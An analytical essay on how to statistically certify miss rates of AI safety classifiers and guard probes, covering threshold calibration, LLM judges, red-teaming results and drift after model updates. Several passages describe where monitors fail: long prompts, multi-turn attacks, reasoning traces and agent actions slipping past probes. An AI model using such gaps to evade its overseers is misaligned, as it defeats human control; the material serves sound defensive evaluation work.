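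A developer can also take a second look without realizing it. A developer who plans to test 299 items, sees one miss and extends the sample to 473 has given the classifier two chances to pass, so the 5% error allowance has to cover both.

Small samples are less of a problem for certificates than for estimates, because the binomial limit already allows for the variance. A test on 20 harmful items with no misses gives an upper limit of 14% on the miss rate, which may be too high to be useful but is as valid as a limit from a larger sample.

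When labels are scarce, every held-out example leaves one fewer for training, but the first few dozen are usually worth holding out. A developer with 500 harmful examples could hold out 59 and still train on 441. If the developer trained on all 500 and the classifier caught every one, they could certify a 5% limit on the miss rate only for a classifier that can be described in at most 32 bits.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

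If a developer sets the threshold on one held-out sample and tests on another, the binomial limit still applies. A developer who applies a correction can use the same sample for both.

Choosing the highest threshold at which the observed miss rate is within the target can leave the true miss rate above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the equivalent method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a target of 5% for the more important type of error. Only about half of the resulting classifiers met the target, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

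Their remedy is to count ranks. Sort the classifier's scores on n held-out harmful items from lowest to highest, put the threshold at the j-th lowest, and flag everything at or above it. The classifier then misses j − 1 of the items, and if there are no ties,

P(true miss rate > α) = P(a binomial variable with n trials and probability α is at most j − 1).

The developer chooses the largest j for which this probability is at most 5%. With 1,000 harmful items and a target miss rate of 5%, the obvious method allows 50 misses, which gives a 54% chance of exceeding the target. The corrected method allows 38. With 59 items, the threshold has to be at the lowest score, and with fewer than 59 no threshold works. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this minimum applies only to the held-out sample. The amount of training data affects the false alarm rate but not the guarantee.

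Conformal calibration also sets thresholds from the ranks of held-out scores, but its basic version gives a weaker guarantee. With 19 harmful items and the threshold at the lowest score, a new harmful item has a 5% chance of scoring below all of them. The miss rate is therefore at most 5% on average over many calibration samples. The developer has only one sample, and the miss rate for that sample has a 38% chance of being above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% again takes 59 items.

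### Cross-validation

Cross-validation does not remove the trade-off between training and testing. For each part of the data, or fold, the developer trains a classifier on the other folds and tests it on that one, so every example is used for both purposes. But the developer then deploys a classifier trained on all the data, and no held-out examples remain to test it.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population more accurately than it estimates the error of the model at hand. In that setting, given the input features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, so a developer could not use it to detect that a training run had gone unusually badly.

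The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are also too narrow, because the folds share training data and their results are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A nested version of cross-validation, which estimates the variance more accurately, gave roughly the right coverage in many of their examples.

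O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive an exact formula for the variance of the cross-validation estimate in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. Each observation contributes to the variance through its own test result and through the classifiers it helps train. To a first approximation, the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds. They also prove that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, which can justify approximate confidence intervals. But these intervals concern the average performance of the training method, and earlier work showed that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution.

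The computation required is a further obstacle for large networks. Ten-fold cross-validation means training ten extra guard models, and leaving out one example at a time means training one for every example. Ghane and Braga-Neto reject resampling for deep learning for this reason. The developer could instead deploy one of the fold classifiers, and the binomial limit from its unseen fold would be valid, but then there would have been no need to train the other nine.

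### When another model supplies the labels

Having a language model label the test data is much cheaper than paying people to do it, but the judge makes mistakes too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a model. On the human-labelled items, they measure how often the judge reports a failure when there is one (the true positive rate, TPR) and when there is none (the false positive rate, FPR). If the system's true failure rate is α, the judge will report failures at the rate

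α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The test certifies that the failure rate is below α if the judge's reported rate is far enough below α′. The required margin accounts for sampling error in the large set and in both measured rates.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two small language models that labelled online comments from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic or not. The judge was a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Over 1,000 trials, the method kept wrongful certifications to about 5%, and with a capable judge it certified good classifiers more often than a test on the human labels alone. In their simulations, 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels were enough for this when the target failure rate was 25%. The toxicity experiment measured overall error, so it doesn't show how well the method would certify a miss rate.

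Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of a wrongful certification to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the sample sizes grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee but don't give a value for the error term. The method also uses a normal approximation, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate for rare failures. The margin can also be much too small. If the judge agrees with all 25 human labels in a calibration set, its estimated error rates are zero, and the margin includes nothing for the uncertainty in those estimates.

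Using a judge can increase the number of human labels needed when harms are rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of the exchanges a classifier passes are harmful, using a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The judge will flag 1% of the passed exchanges even if none are harmful, and the cut-off α′, the share it would flag if 0.1% were harmful, is only 1.094%. To have an even chance of distinguishing these two rates, the developer needs about 30,000 human-labelled harmless exchanges to measure the FPR. Without the judge, the developer would need 2,995 human-labelled passed exchanges, none of them harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful before filtering, neither result would limit the miss rate, because a classifier that flags nothing would also meet the 0.1% target.

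Errors in human labels can also distort the limit. If some items labelled harmful are harmless and the classifier correctly passes them, they count as misses and the limit is too high. Labelling harmful items as harmless is more dangerous. Labellers may overlook the same subtle harms as the classifier, and those items then never enter the harmful test set, which makes the limit too low.

### A guard model that measures its own risk

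*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) is an extreme case of relying on a model's labels. It uses a guard model to check a chatbot's answer claim by claim as the chatbot writes it, and regenerates any claim the guard finds too risky. To certify the result, Kang, Chen and Li run the system on a calibration set of prompts, record a risk score between 0 and 1 for each answer, and compute an upper limit on the average score from two inequalities related to the binomial limit. If every score is zero, the better inequality gives the same limit as Clopper and Pearson's method, so 59 prompts are enough for a limit of 5%.

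The limits were above the average scores on separate test prompts, and usually close to them, in tests on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Each request had text added to get past the chatbot's safeguards. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues chose settings certified to keep the average score below 0.10, and the measured averages stayed below 0.10.

The risk score is the guard model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, so the calculation uses no human labels. If the guard gives a harmful answer a score of 0.01, that answer adds almost nothing to the measured risk. A guard that rated every answer as safe would receive the lowest possible limit, although its miss rate would be 100%. Regenerating claims until the guard accepts them also favours answers that it wrongly scores as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily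 on the guard's quality.

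## How safety classifiers are evaluated and how their miss rates hold up in use

A poor choice of test items can mislead a developer as badly as using a guard model to score its own outputs. A binomial limit on the miss rate holds for harmful items drawn in the same way as the test items, and the developer chooses the source of the test items. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed evaluations of classifiers for production use. Both measured misses on prompts they had kept out of training, and neither offered training-set error as evidence. Keeping test prompts out of training does not establish how closely they resemble the training prompts, or how closely either set resembles what people send later.

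### Anthropic's tests

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of their comparisons, they set the thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Nearly all of WildChat is harmless, so this fixes the false alarm rate but not the miss rate, which has to be measured separately.

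The best linear probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get weapons information out of a chatbot. The test used only exchanges from people whose work had never gone into training. This separation is stricter than removing duplicates, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

If the 7,000 exchanges were independent harmful items, the observed miss rate of 1.4% would give an upper limit of about 1.7% at 95% confidence. But the exchanges came from a smaller number of people. If each person had contributed 100 exchanges that all passed or all failed together, the test would be equivalent to 70 items with one miss, and the upper limit would be 6.6%. The test also relied on language models to identify which answers were harmful enough to count. If some of the 7,000 answers were harmless, the miss rate on the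 harmful ones is higher than 1.4%. The test excluded anything beyond 20,000 tokens, so it gives no upper limit on the miss rate for longer conversations.

Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack whole systems. It recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
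|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate is not a miss rate, because its denominator includes attempts that produced nothing harmful. Its numerator includes only attacks that worked across several questions, so a single harmful answer that got through isn't counted.

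The differences between the newer systems could also be due to chance. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The results also depend on the testers' skill. No participant in the paid programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

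The last column shows flag counts. Of the four systems, the last-generation one refused the most traffic and also had the most vulnerabilities per attempt, so a developer who assumed that frequent refusals meant few misses would have chosen the weakest system.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious safeguards that triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which is also a rate of flags. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. OpenAI retrospectively tested its production safeguards against an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and believes they would have prevented it. Treated as a sample of one harmful item, that result would support an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate.

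### Test items from the training source

A developer who randomly splits one collection of prompts into training and test sets gets a valid upper limit on the miss rate for that collection. Chen (2026) did this in *COGNIT-Guard* with a Chinese-language classifier for questions about law and compliance. After removing exact duplicates, Chen had 3,551 prompts and tested the classifier on 607 that were not in the training set. It classified 600 correctly and raised one false alarm among 238 harmless prompts. It therefore missed six of the 369 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 1.6% with an upper limit of about 3.2%.

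On SafetyBench-ZH, a set of 2,100 general safety questions, the same classifier answered 56.8% correctly. The underlying model had scored 60.3% before its specialised training, so the training made it slightly worse on these questions, even though it produced near-perfect results on the other collection. Mixing general examples into the training data raised the score to 64–65%. These accuracies don't show how many harmful items the classifier would miss, but nobody could have predicted them from the 607 test prompts.

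Tuning on the test data also makes a test less independent of training, though how much varies a lot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The version with the best test score often did much better on the test data than the one they kept. Selecting on the test data would have improved their published results more than it improved the probes.

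They did use test data to draw the curve for a combined system, in which a probe passes uncertain cases to a language model. They argue that this is harmless because it varies only one setting, and a rough calculation supports them. Their published miss rates on short attacks are consistent with a test set of 431 prompts. With a threshold fixed in advance, a measured miss rate of 8.6% on that many prompts puts the upper limit on the true rate about 2.6 percentage points higher. An allowance of 5.9 points covers every possible threshold on a fixed score at once, because thresholds form a very small family, with a VC dimension of 1.

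Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also used their test set to choose how to weight the probe against a second classifier. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made the result look only slightly better than it should. Even if they had tried 100 different weights, correcting for that choice would raise an upper limit of 1.7% only to about 1.9%. Test items from a source that doesn't match future traffic can cause a much larger error.

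### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on prompts from published datasets and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts and recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts.

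Accuracy is a poor way to compare results on the public and new prompts because 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard model that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. These shares assume 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which fit the published accuracies and the stated total of 1,445, although the rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545.

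The accuracies give only a range for the share of harmful prompts each model missed, because the published figures don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model classified correctly.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful not caught, public | Harmful not caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 15–16% | 56–63% |
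| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 51–53% | 70–78% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 51–52% | 74–81% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 41–42% | 45–53% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 66–68% | 68–76% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 47–54% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78–79% | 73–81% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about as large a share of the new harmful prompts as of the public ones, so its drop comes entirely from the mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for generalising best, missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B are real, because chance can't explain changes of that size with 135 harmful prompts.

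Either training overlap or harder prompts could explain the real drops. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, setting harmful requests in plausible professional contexts. On average, the ten models let through 74–88% of the prompts in the five hardest new categories, compared with 8–24% in the categories of the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Guard models from different companies all did badly on the same categories, as one would expect if the prompts were harder. But overlap could produce the same pattern if all the companies had trained on the same public data, and Young acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

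Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. Young's example of a new prompt that gets past guard models is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would ask for ordinary reasons. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but they may have shared a definition of harm that differed from the one used by the guard models' developers.

A better test of overlap would be to write fresh prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, much as the ImageNet study in the previous section did with photographs. The cause of the drop matters for certification. If it was overlap, a clean sample of public-style prompts would reveal the true miss rate. If the new prompts were harder, even a clean sample of public-style prompts would give a low limit that is a poor guide to the miss rate on the new ones. For Qwen3Guard-8B, missing 10%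 of 800 public prompts would support a limit of about 12%, but its miss rate on Young's prompts was at least 64%.

In the study, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B explicitly allowed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts, but it correctly refused only 49.9%. It seems to have given no clear verdict on the rest, and sometimes it answered the request as a chatbot would. Its miss rate in use would be about 12% if the surrounding software blocked unclear outputs and about 50% if it let them through. The template of instructions around the prompt can also affect accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by one point. A certificate therefore has to cover the template and the handling of unclear outputs, as well as the weights and the threshold.

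### Longer prompts and other new kinds of input

Kramár and colleagues studied a change of input more directly. Their probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. The table shows miss rates for three probes trained only on short prompts, one also trained on long prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as the classifier.

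| Harmful test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Attention probe, long training | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |

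The linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Overfitting did not cause this gap, since Kramár and colleagues saw little or none on their validation data. The optimistic bias that bolstering tries to remove was therefore probably small, and even a perfect correction for it would have given a miss rate only for short prompts.

A held-out sample of short prompts would have failed in the same way. A miss rate of 13.7% on 431 prompts gives an upper limit of about 17%. That limit is valid for short attacks, but the overall miss rate would exceed it if long prompts made up more than about 3.5% of harmful traffic. If they made up 10%, the overall miss rate would be 22%. Their share could also rise after deployment, as attackers learn that long prompts get through.

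The redesigned probe handled long prompts without any long training examples, which shows that a miss rate can also hold up on inputs unlike the training data. But Kramár and colleagues had to test on long prompts to establish this. The same probe still missed 42.5% of the prompts from automated red-teaming, and no probe in the table was best on every kind of input.

Guard models show smaller drops when the kind of text changes. Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful material even if the final answer doesn't. Developers have mostly trained guard models on prompts and final answers. On *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.4% on prompts and 75.7% on reasoning. WildGuard's scores were 86.4% and 59.6%. Fourteen of the 18 guard models did best on prompts, then on final answers, and worst on reasoning.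 F1 also depends on the share of harmful items, which was 57% for prompts and 46% for reasoning, so a small part of the drop could occur even if error rates stayed the same.

Agents that send emails or move money for a user can cause another kind of harm. In Ray (2026), *What Can Be Enforced?*, Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations in a hand-made set of 60 labelled actions and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. It missed 46% of the malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Ray attributes the difference to the guard model's categories of harmful content, which only partly fit violations by agents. There were only 35 malicious instructions, so the upper limit on the 46% miss rate is about 61%. The instructions were also tested without the surrounding conversation, which a guard model in use might receive.

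Ray also tried to certify thresholds for 23 models acting as judges, using the conformal method described in the previous section. At a target miss rate of 5%, every threshold was so low that the judge blocked everything, because the method needs 19 instructions and half of 35 is at most 18. At a target of 10%, the judge built on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

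### The same prompts after a model update

A probe's miss rate can change even if people send the same prompts, because an update to the larger model changes the activations that the probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They did this for 16 updates of public language models and tested some of the updates on two datasets.

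They also recorded the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. The table shows three of the updates.

| Update | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | about 1% → 0.06% | 26.2% → 63.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 60.4% → 20.9% |
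| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | 0.986 → 0.986 | about 1% → 1% | 17.1% → 16.3% |

In the first update, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts both fell relative to the threshold. The probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but its miss rate more than doubled because far fewer harmful prompts reached the threshold. This was the only one of 18 comparisons in which the false alarm rate fell by half or more. In ten others it at least doubled, usually with fewer misses. A developer might quickly notice a large rise in false alarms, but a drop looks like an improvement, and the additional misses may go unreported.

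The developer would not have noticed the problem from AUROC, which never changed by more than 0.006. A classifier can also have both a high AUROC and a high miss rate before any update. At a false alarm rate of 1%, probes with an AUROC of about 0.92 missed around 60% of the harmful prompts in one dataset.

Shire and Kim could return the false alarm rate to its target without collecting new labels, by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold, but this doesn't measure the miss rate. A developer who has kept labelled harmful prompts can score those again and compute a new binomial limit on the miss rate, provided nobody used them to train the updated model or adjust the probe. For the first update, the 4,000 harmful test prompts would have supported a limit of about 27% beforehand, and scoring them again afterwards would have revealed the change. The training-set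 estimate would also have to be recomputed, and on the new activations it would measure the error of a probe fitted to the old ones.

### Agents that react to being blocked

Blocking can also change what the classifier has to catch. When a classifier blocks an agent's action, the agent may try something else, so its next action comes from a situation that would not otherwise have arisen. Ray ran an agent through the same 389 test cases with and without a small language model that could block its actions. Attacks succeeded in 38 cases without the blocker and in nine with it. Five of those nine attacks had failed without the blocker. With a second, less restrictive blocker, 29 attacks stopped succeeding and 22 others began to succeed.

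A developer can record an agent's actions without the classifier, label them, and measure the miss rate on them, but the agent's actions will differ once the classifier is running. Ray proves that two systems with the same error rates and the same recorded behaviour can need different amounts of blocking to be safe, because they respond differently to a block. A sample for certification therefore has to come from an agent running with the classifier in place.

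### What a developer can still certify

All these changes defeat training-set estimates and held-out samples from the old distribution alike. If a developer has a limit u for familiar harmful items, and a share s of future ones are of an unfamiliar kind, the overall miss rate can be as high as

(1 − s) × u + s.

With a limit of 1% and a share s of 5%, that is about 6%. The developer cannot estimate s from the original sample, because it contains no unfamiliar items.

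Changes in the mix of familiar kinds of harmful item are easier to handle. A developer can divide harmful items into, say, ten kinds by length, topic and format, and test each separately. To show with 95% confidence that all ten miss rates are at most 5%, the developer needs to test 104 items of each kind, or 1,040 in total, and find no misses. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the ten, so the 5% limit holds for any mix of them, but not if a new kind appears. The developer also needs to repeat the test after each model update and draw new items as people's behaviour changes.

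The European Union's AI Act (2024) has similar but less precise requirements. It defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of a system before the system goes on the market or into service. For systems it classes as high-risk, the training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A misuse filter on a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models classed as a systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act sets no maximum miss rate in either case.

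The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean discuss generalisation bounds in their joint reports on neural networks. Even a tight bound could support a safety classifier only if the training items matched the conditions of use. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe would not have met this condition, because its training set contained no long prompts.
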